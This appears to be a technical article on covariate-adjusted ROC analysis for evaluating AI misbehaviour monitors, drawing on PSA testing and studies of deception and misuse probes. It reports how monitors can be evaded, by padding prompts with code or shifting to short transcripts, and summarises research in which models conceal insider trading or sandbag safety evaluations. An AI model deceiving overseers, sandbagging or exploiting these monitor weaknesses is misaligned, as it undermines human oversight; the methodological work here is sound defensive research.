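# Covariate-adjusted ROC analysis for AI misbehaviour monitors

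## ROC curves, AI monitors and covariates

Covariate-adjusted ROC analysis is a family of statistical methods for judging how well a test tells two groups apart when another property, such as a patient's age, also affects the test's results. Biostatisticians developed these methods for medical tests. The same problem arises with AI monitors, the automatic procedures that developers use to catch an AI system lying, helping an attacker or otherwise misbehaving. Researchers usually grade a monitor by a single number, the area under the ROC curve (AUROC) on a test set of transcripts. If the misbehaving transcripts in that set are longer than the innocent ones, answer different prompts or come from a different model, the AUROC may reflect those differences as well as the monitor's ability to detect misbehaviour.

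A transcript is the record of a query to a language model, the model's reply, and any reasoning or tool use in between. A case is a transcript that contains the misbehaviour in question, and a control is a transcript without it. In medicine, a case is a person with the disease and a control is a person without it. A monitor, in the broad sense, is any procedure that scores a model's output or internal state for suspected misbehaviour, with higher scores meaning more suspicion.

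### How a monitor arrives at a score

Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, distinguish monitors by their input. A text monitor is a second language model that reads the text going into and out of the monitored model. An activation monitor, or probe, is a far smaller classifier that uses the monitored model's activations, the long lists of numbers it computes internally at each token (a word or piece of a word). The probe needs little extra computation because it reuses these numbers.

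The simplest probe is linear. It multiplies each activation by a weight learned from labelled transcripts, adds up the products to get one score per token, and averages over the transcript. With n tokens, activations x₁ to xₙ and weights w, the score is

s = (w·x₁ + w·x₂ + … + w·xₙ) / n

In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) used a function to map the result to the range from 0 to 1. They also tried other ways of combining the tokens, such as taking the highest token score or a weighted average.

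A prompted monitor is a text monitor made of a general-purpose language model and a written instruction to look for trouble. Its answer has to be converted into a number before a threshold can be varied. McKenzie and colleagues gave the monitoring model two possible continuations, one calling the exchange high-stakes and the other low-stakes, and converted the likelihood of each into a probability. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) asked GPT-5.5 Pro to grade from 0 to 10 its confidence that another model had lied, and counted 8 or more as a lie. Some prompted monitors return only a verdict, which leaves no threshold to vary. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) used Gemini as a classifier in this way in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*.

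Either type of monitor can serve as a lie detector. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) start from the definition that an AI lies if it "states something it believes to be false". In the lie-detection study within *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026), each row of data is one query with one reply, and the label records whether the reply is a lie. Cooney and colleagues compared four detectors. One was the GPT-5.5 Pro judge, and another was a probe that averages over the tokens of the reply. A third, a probe of their own design, scores the model's activations at its yes or no answer to the question "did you lie in the last message?" The fourth uses no activations. It is a classifier that takes the model's relative probabilities of yes and no on 50 unrelated yes/no questions asked after the suspect reply.

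### From scores to the ROC curve

The monitor flags every transcript that scores at or above a chosen threshold. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of cases it flags, and the false positive rate (FPR) is the share of controls it flags. Lowering the threshold never reduces either rate.

Developers often fix an acceptable FPR and measure the resulting TPR. Alfano and colleagues set each monitor's threshold so that it flagged at most 5% of harmless validation transcripts. Their probe then caught 93.1% of the harmful passages in the test set, compared with 72.7% for a text monitor running on the model Kimi K3. Thresholds are easy to set incorrectly. When Cooney and colleagues re-implemented an earlier deception probe, they found that its released code had set the threshold from the scores of individual tokens, although the written method used each transcript's average score. Correcting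 this cut the TPR on one dataset from 96% to 73.2%.

Rodríguez-Álvarez and Inácio (2020), in *ROCnReg*, define the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve as the set of all FPR and TPR pairs that a test produces across all possible thresholds, so using it doesn't require choosing one threshold. The graph has FPR on the horizontal axis and TPR on the vertical axis. The AUROC is the area under the curve. It is also the probability that a randomly chosen case scores higher than a randomly chosen control, which is the more important meaning here. A monitor that does no better than chance has an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect one has 1.0.

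Six invented transcripts, three cases and three controls, are enough to see that the two meanings agree. The length column can wait.

| Transcript | Kind | Length | Score | TPR with the threshold at this score | FPR with the threshold at this score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | case | long | 0.9 | 1/3 | 0 |
| B | control | long | 0.7 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| C | case | long | 0.6 | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| D | control | short | 0.4 | 2/3 | 2/3 |
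| E | case | short | 0.3 | 1 | 2/3 |
| F | control | short | 0.2 | 1 | 1 |

Three cases and three controls make nine pairs. Case A outscores all three controls, case C outscores D and F but scores below B, and case E outscores only F. The case scores higher in 3 + 2 + 1 = 6 of the 9 pairs, so the AUROC is 6/9, or about 0.67. (A tie would count as half.) The ROC curve rises in steps, with a height of 1/3 over the first third of the FPR axis, 2/3 over the second and 1 over the last, so the area under it is also 1/9 + 2/9 + 3/9 = 6/9.

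The pair probability is convenient, but nobody who runs a monitor is given two transcripts and told that exactly one contains misbehaviour. Janes, Longton and Pepe (2009), in *Accommodating covariates in receiver operating characteristic analysis*, raise the same objection to the covariate-adjusted measure in medicine and prefer to report the TPR at a chosen FPR. The two measures can give very different impressions. McKenzie and colleagues' preferred probe had a mean AUROC above 0.95 on their development data, yet on the test data their best probe caught only 43% of high-stakes exchanges at an FPR of 1%. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (2026) reproduces a deception probe with an AUROC of 0.963 that caught 86.7% of positive cases at the same FPR.

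A high AUROC shows that a monitor's scores separate a particular set of cases from a particular set of controls, but not what the monitor is detecting. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026) notes that an activation monitor with an AUROC of 0.998 does not necessarily identify malicious content.

### Covariates

A covariate is any recorded property of a transcript or patient other than the label. Examples are a transcript's length, topic, prompt and source model, or a patient's age. A nuisance covariate affects the score but is not what the test is meant to detect.

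Prostate-specific antigen (PSA), a protein doctors measure in the blood when they suspect prostate cancer, is a good medical example because it rises with age in men without cancer. *The Distribution of PSA Age-Specific Profiles in Healthy Irish Men* puts the 95th centile at 4 ng/mL for a man of 60 and just under 5 for a man of 65. A fixed threshold of 4 would therefore flag one in twenty healthy men at 60 and more at 65. In *The influence of age and the presence of prostate cancer*, Rusbridge, Caglic and colleagues (2026) studied men referred with suspected prostate cancer. PSA rose by about 0.17 ng/mL per year of age, and the slope did not differ significantly between men with and without clinically significant cancer.

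Age also differed between the two groups. Rusbridge and colleagues counted significant cancer in 6 of the 48 men in their forties and 191 of the 384 in their seventies. An older man was thus more likely to be a case and more likely to have a high reading for reasons unrelated to cancer. NICE, which issues clinical guidance in England, recommends referral thresholds that rise with age, from above 2.5 ng/mL for men in their forties to above 6.5 for men in their seventies. But in a cohort of 2,767 men, *Re-evaluating the diagnostic efficacy of PSA as a referral test* found that age-specific thresholds predicted significant cancer about as well as a single threshold of 3 ng/mL. Even when a covariate clearly affects the score, adjusting for it may not improve decisions.

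Length can do to an AI monitor what age does to PSA, and on a larger scale. Kramár and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, trained probes to spot requests for help with cyber attacks among prompts to Gemini. To test long inputs, they took harmless coding requests and padded them with code from public repositories, to more than 900,000 tokens on average. One probe, which adds up the highest token scores found by 20 separate scoring rules, flagged 1.12% of the short harmless prompts. At the same threshold it flagged 82.14% of the padded ones. The requests were as innocent as before, but a maximum over 900,000 tokens has many more chances to land on something that looks alarming. Averaging pulls the other way, since a brief malicious request drowns in a mass of ordinary code: a linear probe that averages over tokens missed 13.69% of short attacks and 99.13% of long ones. (The padding adds code as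 well as length, so these figures cannot separate the two.)

With effects this large, the make-up of a test set can determine how well a monitor scores. The 20-rule probe missed 9.51% of the short attacks and none of the long ones. On a hypothetical test set of the long attacks and the short harmless prompts, the probe would have a TPR of 100% and an FPR of about 1%. On a test set of the short attacks and the long harmless prompts, the same probe at the same threshold would have a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 82%. Kramár and colleagues did not combine the sets in either way, but they report the error rate on each set separately, which makes these calculations possible.

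### Which pairs the AUROC counts

The AUROC takes in such differences because it counts every pair of a case and a control, whether or not the two resemble each other in anything else. In the table of invented transcripts, two of the three cases are long and two of the three controls are short. Only four of the nine pairs match in length: A with B, C with B, E with D and E with F. The case wins two of these and loses two, which is exactly chance. In the other five pairs a long transcript meets a short one, and there the case wins four times. The AUROC of 0.67 is the average over all nine:

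(4/9 × 1/2) + (5/9 × 4/5) = 6/9

That AUROC exceeds 0.5 only because it includes comparisons between transcripts of different lengths. Among transcripts of equal length, the monitor shows no ability to detect misbehaviour, though the AUROC alone would suggest a modest ability.

Test sets normally contain many mismatched pairs. If a share a of the cases and a share b of the controls are long, the share of pairs that differ in length is a(1 − b) + (1 − a)b. Even in a balanced set, where half of each group is long, half of the pairs are mismatched. A covariate with more values produces more mismatched pairs. If ten prompts are equally common among cases and among controls, nine in ten pairs join transcripts from different prompts. Rusbridge and colleagues' counts of men by decade of life imply that about 63% of the pairs in their cohort join a man with significant cancer and a man without it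 from a different decade. When cases and controls have the same mix of lengths, the differences in length mostly add noise, which can make the monitor look worse than it is at any one length, rather than better.

In the extreme case, no positive example shares a covariate value with any negative one. Von Klinski and colleagues built a test set in which every truthful answer came from a model with a standing instruction to be a helpful assistant, and every falsehood came from the same model with an instruction to play someone such as a flat-earther. The instruction alone predicts the label perfectly. They point out that such a set cannot show whether a probe detects truth or only the difference between the instructions.

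### Three views of what to report

One view is that the ordinary, pooled figure is the right one to publish. A deployed monitor applies its threshold to all transcripts, long and short, so its users will get its accuracy over the whole mixture. If misbehaving transcripts do tend to be longer, length is evidence that a monitor can legitimately use.

On the adjusted view, a monitor should get credit only for what it adds once the covariate is fixed. The analysis therefore compares each case only with controls that share its length, prompt or source model, then averages the results into one curve, the covariate-adjusted ROC curve (AROC). On this view, the invented monitor above should score 0.5.

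Supporters of reporting results separately for each kind of case distrust any single figure, pooled or adjusted, because an average hides differences between kinds. A monitor may catch crude lies and miss subtle ones, or work on short prompts and fail on long ones. Separate results are also meant to guard against spectrum bias, which arises when a test is evaluated on a different mix of cases and controls from the one found in use.

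## The case for pooled accuracy

Many operators give a monitor one threshold and apply it to every transcript, whatever its length, topic or prompt. The pooled ROC curve shows how accurate the monitor is under that policy. Janes and Pepe (2006) acknowledge this in *Adjusting for Covariate Effects on Classification Accuracy Using the Covariate-Adjusted ROC Curve*, although they go on to argue for an alternative.

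Write z for a covariate value, such as "long", and c for the threshold. Then

pooled TPR at c = sum over z of (share of cases with value z) × (TPR at c among transcripts with value z)

pooled FPR at c = sum over z of (share of controls with value z) × (FPR at c among transcripts with value z)

*Bayesian nonparametric inference for the covariate-adjusted ROC curve* (2018) also describes the pooled curve as an average of covariate-specific rates at a common threshold. The averages for cases and controls use different weights whenever the covariate is distributed differently in the two groups, so length affects the result. In the previous section's six invented transcripts, a threshold of 0.6 flags every long transcript and no short one. At that threshold the monitor is only sorting by length, yet it catches two of the three cases and wrongly flags one of the three controls. An operator whose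 traffic has the same make-up will get those same rates.

Kramár and colleagues chose the threshold for each of their Gemini probes by minimising a weighted average of its error rates on validation data. They gave a weight of 50 to false alarms on ordinary traffic, 5 to missed attacks, and 2 to false alarms on harmless security questions that resemble attacks. They reasoned that because attacks are very rare, a probe should almost never flag ordinary prompts, but that occasional false alarms on security questions are acceptable. On the test data, the probe they selected flagged 0.7% of ordinary short prompts and 6.71% of the short security questions. The weights reflect how serious each error is rather than each group's share of traffic, so the weighted error is not strictly a pooled rate. But a figure computed with the FPR held equal in both groups would describe a policy these developers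 did not want.

### One budget of false alarms

Alfano and colleagues note that blocking too many conversations makes a service unusable, and an operator usually has a single limit on mistaken blocks. In *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), the researchers calibrated their classifiers for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear misuse to refuse 0.1% of the conversations in WildChat, a collection of general chat. At that rate, a service with a million harmless conversations a day would refuse 1,000 of them.

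Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026), in *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, treat the allowance as a constraint, aiming to catch as many cases as possible while keeping the overall FPR below 10%. They avoid the F1 score, a standard summary of a classifier's accuracy, because it depends on how common misuse is, and misuse is much rarer in real traffic than in a benchmark. TPR, FPR and AUROC don't depend on this, so a test set can contain a much higher share of cases than real traffic and still give the right curve, as long as its cases and controls each resemble real ones.

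The operator does have to count false alarms in the right unit. If an agent's task gives the monitor ten chances to raise an alarm, an FPR of 5% at each chance becomes about 40% for the task, by the calculation in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, which assumes independent chances. A pooled FPR per message can therefore look acceptable even when the rate per task is too high.

### Why a nuisance covariate can be worth using

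McIntosh and Pepe (2002), in *Combining several screening tests*, proved that no combination of markers has a higher ROC curve at any point than the risk score, the probability of disease given all the markers. Their proof uses the Neyman–Pearson lemma, which shows that among all rules with a given FPR, the highest TPR comes from flagging the observations with the highest ratio of probability among cases to probability among controls. The risk score ranks observations in the same order as this ratio. The result holds regardless of why a marker is associated with the disease, so if long transcripts contain more misbehaviour, an ideal monitor will use length.

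Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues (2017), in *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness*, reached a related result about pretrial detention. They supposed that detaining a defendant is worthwhile whenever the probability of a violent crime exceeds a fixed level. The best rule then applies the same probability threshold to everyone. Requiring an equal FPR in each racial group generally leads to different thresholds and prevents fewer crimes. Using data on 3,377 defendants in Broward County, Florida, and a fixed detention rate of 30%, they estimated that this requirement would raise violent crime by released defendants by 7%. However, among defendants who committed no violent crime afterwards, the single threshold detained 32% of those who were black and 14% of those who were white.

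The covariate-adjusted curve has the same requirement, since Janes and Pepe define it by thresholds that give every covariate value an equal FPR. Unequal false alarm rates for long and short transcripts don't raise a comparable question of justice, though users who work with long documents may disagree. An operator therefore has less reason to give up pooled accuracy to equalize them.

Suppose, as an invented example, that 10,000 transcripts include 100 cases of misbehaviour, and that 80 of those cases are in the 2,000 long transcripts. Among long and short transcripts alike, the monitor can catch 20% of cases at a false positive rate of 0.25%, 40% at 1%, or 70% at 4%.

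| Policy | Long: cases caught | Long: false alarms | Short: cases caught | Short: false alarms | Total caught | Total false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FPR of 1% at each length | 32 | 19 | 8 | 80 | 40 | 99 |
| FPR of 4% for long, 0.25% for short | 56 | 77 | 4 | 20 | 60 | 97 |

Allocating most of the budget to long transcripts catches 50% more cases, with slightly fewer false alarms. A monitor that tends to score long transcripts higher could produce this split with a single threshold. At an overall FPR of about 1%, its TPR would be 60% on the pooled curve, which matches the operator's results, and 40% on the adjusted curve.

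Both proofs concern probabilities, but a monitor's raw score is rarely a calibrated probability. A single threshold on the raw score may give prompt length far more influence than the evidence warrants, as with the Gemini probe that flagged 82% of harmless long prompts. The pooled curve penalises this error only if the test set contains enough long harmless prompts.

### Length as a warning sign

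Wang and Li (2026), in *HalluCXR*, propose using length openly. They asked six vision-language models, which take an image and text as input, to do three things for each of 856 chest radiographs: describe all findings, answer yes or no about a specific finding, and give a differential diagnosis. This produced 15,408 outputs. A case here is an output with a hallucination, meaning the model invented a finding or omitted a real one.

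Outputs with hallucinations averaged 1,297 characters, and those without averaged 402. Length alone had an AUROC of 0.782 across all models and up to 0.908 for a single model. Flagging outputs above 745 characters gave a TPR of 68.7% and an FPR of 10.7%. Wang and Li also fitted a logistic model with length, the model's stated confidence, the type of query and the complexity of the image. Its AUROC was 0.858, compared with 0.843 for a logistic model with only length, so the other three inputs added 0.015. This difference measures incremental value, which is a separate question from adjustment. Wang and Li conclude that a character count can pick out outputs for human review without access to the correct diagnosis or the model's activations.

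A logistic model whose only input is length should rank outputs in the same order as length itself, and so have the same AUROC, yet the two figures are 0.843 and 0.782. Wang and Li don't explain the gap, but they may have computed the figures on different subsets of the outputs. Either number is high enough for the practical argument, because counting characters takes almost no compute.

### A probe for strategic deception

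The best-known pooled results for a lie detector come from Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes*. They wanted a monitor for cases where a model's output looks harmless but its internal reasoning does not. They built two training sets for probes on Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, one contrasting instructions to be honest with instructions to be deceptive, and the other made up of responses to simple roleplaying scenarios in which the model has an opportunity to lie. According to *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026), they compared several types of probe, including logistic regression, the difference between the average activations of the two classes, and probes on the features of a sparse autoencoder, a network that splits activations into simpler components. Logistic regression was best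 at separating deceptive responses from unrelated text.

The evaluation used more realistic settings than the training. In some, the model conceals insider trading, and in others it deliberately underperforms on safety evaluations, known as sandbagging. *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection* (2026) describes similar scenarios. A model acting as a trader either decides whether to admit that it used insider information or, having already hidden this, is asked to confirm that it used none. In the sandbagging scenario, the model is told to do badly on some tasks and behave normally on others. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues used on-policy responses, meaning that Llama produced them itself.

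"Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes" describes a probe that separated deceptive from honest responses with AUROCs between 0.96 and 0.999, depending on the dataset. With the threshold set to flag 1% of chat responses unrelated to deception, the probe caught 95–99% of the deceptive responses. The second result is more useful to an operator. Ordinary chat makes up most of a deployed model's traffic, so a threshold set on ordinary chat comes close to the false alarm budget the operator will have to meet.

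As with McKenzie and colleagues' probes, a high AUROC doesn't guarantee a result like that. In *AgentDecept* (2026), a linear probe for falsification by AI agents had an AUROC of 0.979, within the range that Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues report. It caught 18.9% of the positive trajectories at an FPR of 1% on neutral turns, and 56.8% at 2%. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* reports a probe with an AUROC of 0.922 that caught none of 38 cases at a threshold meant to keep false alarms to 5%, although its author considered 38 cases too few for a firm conclusion. On the pooled view's own terms, a developer should therefore publish the TPR at the FPR the operator can tolerate, with the AUROC as a supplement.

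Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues consider probes promising for future monitoring but call current performance "insufficient as a robust defence against deception". Their probe sometimes fired on honest responses for no obvious reason. It fired far less on chat unrelated to deception, which they took as a hint that it may partly respond to deception as a topic, even when the text is honest. Other researchers later tested this by holding the prompt fixed.

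### When the cue stops predicting

The pooled view assumes that the link between cue and misbehaviour is the same in deployment as in the test set. It also assumes that the developer claims only that the monitor flags cases of misbehaviour, not that it detects deception or harmful intent itself.

The invented monitor's 60% TPR depends heavily on the first assumption. Suppose that attackers notice the extra scrutiny of long transcripts and switch to short ones, so that only 20 of the 100 cases are long. The controls, the threshold and the monitor's ability within each length stay the same. The monitor now catches 14 long cases and 16 short ones, 30 in all, while the policy with an equal FPR at each length would still catch 40. Using length as a cue raised the TPR by 20 points in the test but now lowers it by 10. The number of false alarms, which the operator is more likely to be tracking,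 hasn't changed.

In *HalluCXR*, how well length predicts hallucination depends on the type of query. Length had an AUROC of 0.789 within requests for a differential diagnosis, 0.645 within requests to describe all findings, and 0.449, slightly worse than chance, within yes/no questions. Much of the pooled AUROC reflects differences between query types, because the yes/no answers were short, the diagnoses were long, and five of the six models hallucinated in more than 96% of their diagnoses. Wang and Li report these figures and recommend length only for the two open types of query. A hospital that asked only yes/no questions would get almost no benefit from the 745-character threshold, since those answers averaged 299 characters, even though between 21% and 65% of them, depending on the model, contained a hallucination.

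Attackers can break a cue without knowing about it. Kramár and colleagues' averaging linear probe failed on long prompts that no adversary had tuned, and pasting in a repository was enough to produce one.

### Flagging is a weaker claim than detecting

The second assumption fails when a developer cites a good pooled figure as proof that a monitor recognises the misbehaviour itself. Schwarz (2026), in *The Entanglement Wall*, tested this with probes on five language models. He trained each probe on 100 harmful requests and 100 ordinary ones, and chose its threshold to catch about 95% of a separate set of harmful requests. On a broad test of harmful against harmless requests, the probes had AUROCs of 0.996 to 0.999.

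Schwarz then applied the same probes to 70 pairs of requests. Both requests in a pair had the same topic and similar phrasing, but one asked for help with something harmful and the other for help with legitimate work, such as analysing malware rather than deploying it. The AUROCs fell to between 0.701 and 0.860. With the original thresholds, the probes still caught 94–100% of the harmful requests, but they also blocked 69–99% of the harmless ones, including 69 of the 70 for the probe on Llama. The probes had learned to recognise dangerous subjects much better than harmful requests. In the three models Schwarz checked, probes trained on matched pairs could tell the two kinds of request apart, so the activations of those models did contain the distinction.

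The broad AUROC can still be a sound forecast for a general chatbot. On XSTest, a standard set of 250 harmless test prompts, the same thresholds blocked few requests. An operator whose users seldom discuss malware might be content with such a probe, but at a security company it would block most of the staff's work.

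## The case for covariate adjustment

Researchers who compare two treatments usually adjust for differences between the patient groups. If the patients on the new drug were younger, for example, the analysis compares patients of the same age. In *Adjusting for Covariates in Studies of Diagnostic, Screening, or Prognostic Markers*, Janes and Pepe (2007) pointed out that studies of how well a medical marker separates cases from controls had paid little attention to covariate adjustment, and proposed using it there too.

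Janes and Pepe's main example is prostate-specific antigen (PSA). Older men have both higher PSA and more cancer, so Janes and Pepe consider the pooled ROC curve overly optimistic because some of its accuracy comes from age. A doctor who orders a PSA test already knows the patient's age, so the useful question is how well PSA separates men of that age who have cancer from those who don't. An operator likewise knows a transcript's length before any monitor scores it.

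Janes and Pepe distinguish two effects a covariate can have. It may shift the scores of cases and controls alike, as when one hospital's equipment gives higher readings than another's. The test then works equally well at both hospitals, but a common threshold produces a higher FPR at the hospital with the higher readings. A covariate may also change how well the test separates cases from controls, as when advanced disease is easier to detect than early disease. Adjustment mainly corrects for shifts. When the covariate changes the separation, the adjusted curve is still defined, but it is an average of differing curves.

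### Defining the adjusted curve

Write Y for a transcript's score and Z for its covariate value. For each value z, let q_z(t) be the threshold that a share t of the controls with that value exceed. If z is "long" and t is 1%, for example, q_z(t) is the score that only 1% of long controls exceed. Janes and Pepe define the covariate-adjusted ROC curve as

AROC(t) = P(Y > q_Z(t)), where Y and Z belong to a randomly chosen case

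At an FPR of t, the covariate-adjusted ROC curve gives the TPR of a policy that sets a separate threshold for each covariate value so that every group has an FPR of t. The overall FPR is therefore also t.

The curve can be rewritten in three ways, each of which is useful for something. To write it as a weighted average, split the cases by covariate value and let p_case(z) be the share with value z. Among those cases, the probability of exceeding q_z(t) is the TPR on the covariate-specific ROC curve, ROC_z(t). Therefore

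AROC(t) = sum over z of p_case(z) × ROC_z(t)

The weights come from the cases alone because a TPR is a share of cases. If the covariate-specific curves are all the same, the AROC equals that common curve, whatever the weights. As Rodríguez-Álvarez and Inácio stress, the pooled curve can be misleading even then, because a single threshold on the raw scores gives a different FPR in each group.

The AROC also describes how high the cases rank among comparable controls. A case's placement value, PV, is the share of controls with the same covariate value that score below it. A long case that outscores 97% of long controls has a PV of 0.97. Leaving ties aside, a case exceeds the threshold q_z(t) when no more than a share t of the comparable controls score above it, which is to say when 1 − PV is at most t. So

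AROC(t) = P(1 − PV ≤ t)

and the AROC is the cumulative distribution of 1 − PV among cases. (Readers who consult *Bayesian nonparametric inference for the covariate-adjusted ROC curve* should note that it uses "placement value" for 1 − PV, so low values are good there.)

Finally, the AROC is an ordinary pooled ROC curve drawn from standardised scores. To standardise, a developer replaces the score of every transcript, case or control, with its percentile among controls of the same length, much as paediatricians express a child's weight as a percentile for height and sex. The controls' percentiles are then spread evenly between 0 and 1 at every length, so a single threshold of 1 − t flags a share t of controls at each length. The TPR at that threshold is the share of cases whose percentile exceeds it, P(PV > 1 − t), which equals AROC(t). A developer can keep the usual ROC software and change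 only the scores.

The area under the curve, the AAUC, follows from the placement values. For a quantity between 0 and 1, the area under the cumulative distribution is one minus the mean. The mean of 1 − PV is one minus the mean PV, so

AAUC = mean PV among cases

Each case's PV is the probability that it outscores a random control with the same covariate value. The AAUC is therefore the probability that a random case outscores a random control with the same covariate value.

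The six invented transcripts from the first section can be used as a quick check. Case A outscored the only long control, so its PV is 1. Case C scored below that control, so its PV is 0. Case E outscored one of the two short controls, so its PV is 0.5. The mean PV is 0.5, compared with a pooled AUROC of 0.67.

Janes and Pepe note two properties of the AROC that are useful for AI monitors. Any increasing transformation of the scores leaves the AROC unchanged, so a probe can output either a raw sum or a probability. The AROC also doesn't depend on how many controls of each kind the test set contains, as long as the controls of each kind are a fair sample. Adding 10,000 short harmless prompts to a test set may raise the pooled AUROC considerably, but it will change the AAUC only through sampling error.

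### Estimating it from data

Janes and colleagues give a procedure that needs only the scores, the labels and the covariate:

1. Using the controls alone, estimate the distribution of scores at each covariate value.
2. Find each case's placement value in the distribution for its own covariate value.
3. Average the placement values to get the AAUC. To get the AROC at an FPR of t, take the share of cases whose placement value is above 1 − t.

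The stratified form of the procedure suits a covariate with few values, such as the source model. The analyst sorts the controls into groups, or strata, by covariate value. A case's PV is then the share of controls in its stratum that score below it, plus half the share that tie with it. The software by Janes and colleagues requires at least two controls in every stratum that contains a case, and it drops strata without cases. Even 50 controls in a stratum are too few to set an FPR of 1%, because PVs then move in steps of 0.02.

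For a continuous covariate such as length, the analyst can fit a regression to the controls:

Y = β₀ + β₁Z + ε

If the error ε is normally distributed with standard deviation σ, a case with score y and covariate value z has

PV = Φ((y − β₀ − β₁z) / σ)

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. If the errors aren't normal, the analyst can replace Φ with the observed distribution of the controls' standardised residuals. It is important to leave the cases out of this regression. If cases tend to be longer and also score higher because of the misbehaviour, including them would make the estimated effect of length too large, and the adjustment would then remove part of the signal it is meant to measure.

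The regression form gives more precise estimates than the stratified form from the same data, provided the model is right. Janes and Pepe compared the two on 5,000 simulated datasets that followed a normal linear model. At an FPR of 5%, the variance of the regression estimate was 50% to 61% of that of the stratified estimate, depending on the sample size. At an FPR of 50%, it was about 80%. The gain is greatest at the low FPRs that operators care about, but a mistake in the model is also likely to do most harm there, because the thresholds depend on the tail of the control distribution. A straight line is a doubtful model for scores like those of the 20-rule Gemini probe, which flagged most very long harmless prompts.

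Later Bayesian estimators relax the model's assumptions. *Bayesian nonparametric inference for the covariate-adjusted ROC curve* follows the same steps but replaces the straight line with splines, which are smooth curves made of joined polynomials, and the normal error with a mixture of normal distributions. The whole shape of the control distribution can then change with the covariate. The method can take several covariates at once, continuous or categorical, and the same calculation produces an interval around the curve. An earlier kernel method was also flexible but could handle only one continuous covariate. Rodríguez-Álvarez and Inácio include all of these estimators in their free R package, ROCnReg.

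Janes and colleagues applied the regression form to two hearing tests for newborns, using data on 5,056 ears, 149 of them impaired. After adjustment for age and sex, the AAUC was 0.63 for one test and 0.60 for the other. At an FPR of 20%, the tests detected 35% and 33% of impaired ears. Neither difference was statistically significant. The pooled and adjusted ROC curves coincide exactly when the covariate has no effect on the controls' scores. In this study, age and sex explained less than 1% of the variation in the scores of unimpaired ears, so a pooled analysis would probably have produced similar figures.

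### Where the inflation enters

For a case and a control picked independently at random, the probability that the case has covariate value z and the control has value z′ is p_case(z) × p_control(z′). Let A(z, z′) be the probability that a case at z outscores a control at z′. Then

pooled AUROC = sum over z and z′ of p_case(z) × p_control(z′) × A(z, z′)

AAUC = sum over z of p_case(z) × A(z, z)

The AAUC contains only terms in which the case and the control share a covariate value. The pooled AUROC also contains terms such as A(long, short), which compares long cases with short controls. If long transcripts score higher for any reason, A(long, short) will be high and A(short, long) will be low. When pairs of a long case and a short control greatly outnumber pairs of a short case and a long control, the high term outweighs the low one and inflates the pooled AUROC.

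Deleting the mismatched pairs from a test set doesn't necessarily produce the AAUC, because the remaining pairs are weighted by p_case(z) × p_control(z) rather than p_case(z). The two calculations agree only in special cases, such as when the monitor is equally accurate at every covariate value.

An invented example shows how large the inflation can be. Suppose a monitor's scores for controls are normally distributed with standard deviation 1, with a mean of 0 for short controls and 2 for long ones. Cases score 0.5 higher than controls of the same length, so the monitor has a real but weak signal. In the test set, 80% of the cases are long, compared with 20% of the controls.

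Yao, Craiu and Reiser (2007), in *Nonparametric Covariate Adjustment for Receiver Operating Characteristic Curves*, give the formula for the AUROC at a fixed covariate value when scores are normal: Φ of the difference in means divided by the square root of the summed variances. Here both variances are 1, and the same formula works for pairs of different lengths:

A(z, z′) = Φ((mean for cases at z − mean for controls at z′) / √2)

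For two transcripts of equal length, the difference in means is 0.5 and A is 0.638. For a long case and a short control, the difference is 2.5, and for a short case and a long control it is −1.5.

| Case | Control | Share of pairs | Probability that the case scores higher | Contribution to pooled AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| long | long | 0.16 | 0.638 | 0.102 |
| short | short | 0.16 | 0.638 | 0.102 |
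| long | short | 0.64 | 0.961 | 0.615 |
| short | long | 0.04 | 0.144 | 0.006 |
| All pairs | | 1.00 | | 0.825 |

The pooled AUROC is 0.825 and the AAUC is 0.638. Three quarters of the pooled figure comes from pairs in which the case is long and the control is short. Ranking the transcripts only by whether they are long would give an AUROC of 0.80 on this test set.

When the signal is removed, cases and controls of the same length have identical scores on average. The AAUC falls to 0.500, as it should, but the pooled AUROC is still 0.753. A developer who saw only the pooled AUROC would conclude that the monitor detects misbehaviour moderately well, when its scores depend only on length and noise.

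### The same monitor at a low false positive rate

With the signal restored, a single threshold must be about 3.65 to give an overall FPR of 1%. The table compares this threshold with separate ones for short and long transcripts.

| Policy | FPR, long | FPR, short | Overall FPR | TPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One threshold of 3.65 | 5% | 0.01% | 1% | 10% |
| Length-specific thresholds | 1% | 1% | 1% | 3.4% |

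The pooled TPR is three times the adjusted TPR at the same overall FPR. Part of this difference doesn't depend on the monitor. Flagging a random 5% of long transcripts and no short ones would also give an overall FPR of 1%, and would catch 4% of the cases, which is more than the monitor catches with length-specific thresholds.

For the reasons in the previous section, an operator whose traffic has this make-up should still prefer the single threshold. Even an optimal combination of score and length would not do noticeably better at that FPR. The adjusted figures instead measure how much the monitor's score adds once a transcript's length is known. Someone who wants to know whether a probe has learned to recognise deception, or which of two probes to develop further, needs the adjusted figures. The pooled figures also obscure a drawback of the single threshold, which is that it almost never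 flags a short transcript. Its TPR is 12.5% for long cases and less than 0.1% for short ones.

### Pooling can also understate accuracy

The direction of the error depends on how the covariate is distributed. In the next table, only the shares of long transcripts change; the monitor stays the same. The AAUC is 0.638 in every row, or 0.500 when the monitor has no signal.

| Cases that are long | Controls that are long | Pooled AUROC | Pooled AUROC without a signal |
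|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 20% | 0.825 | 0.753 |
| 80% | 80% | 0.611 | 0.500 |
| 50% | 50% | 0.596 | 0.500 |
| 20% | 80% | 0.335 | 0.247 |

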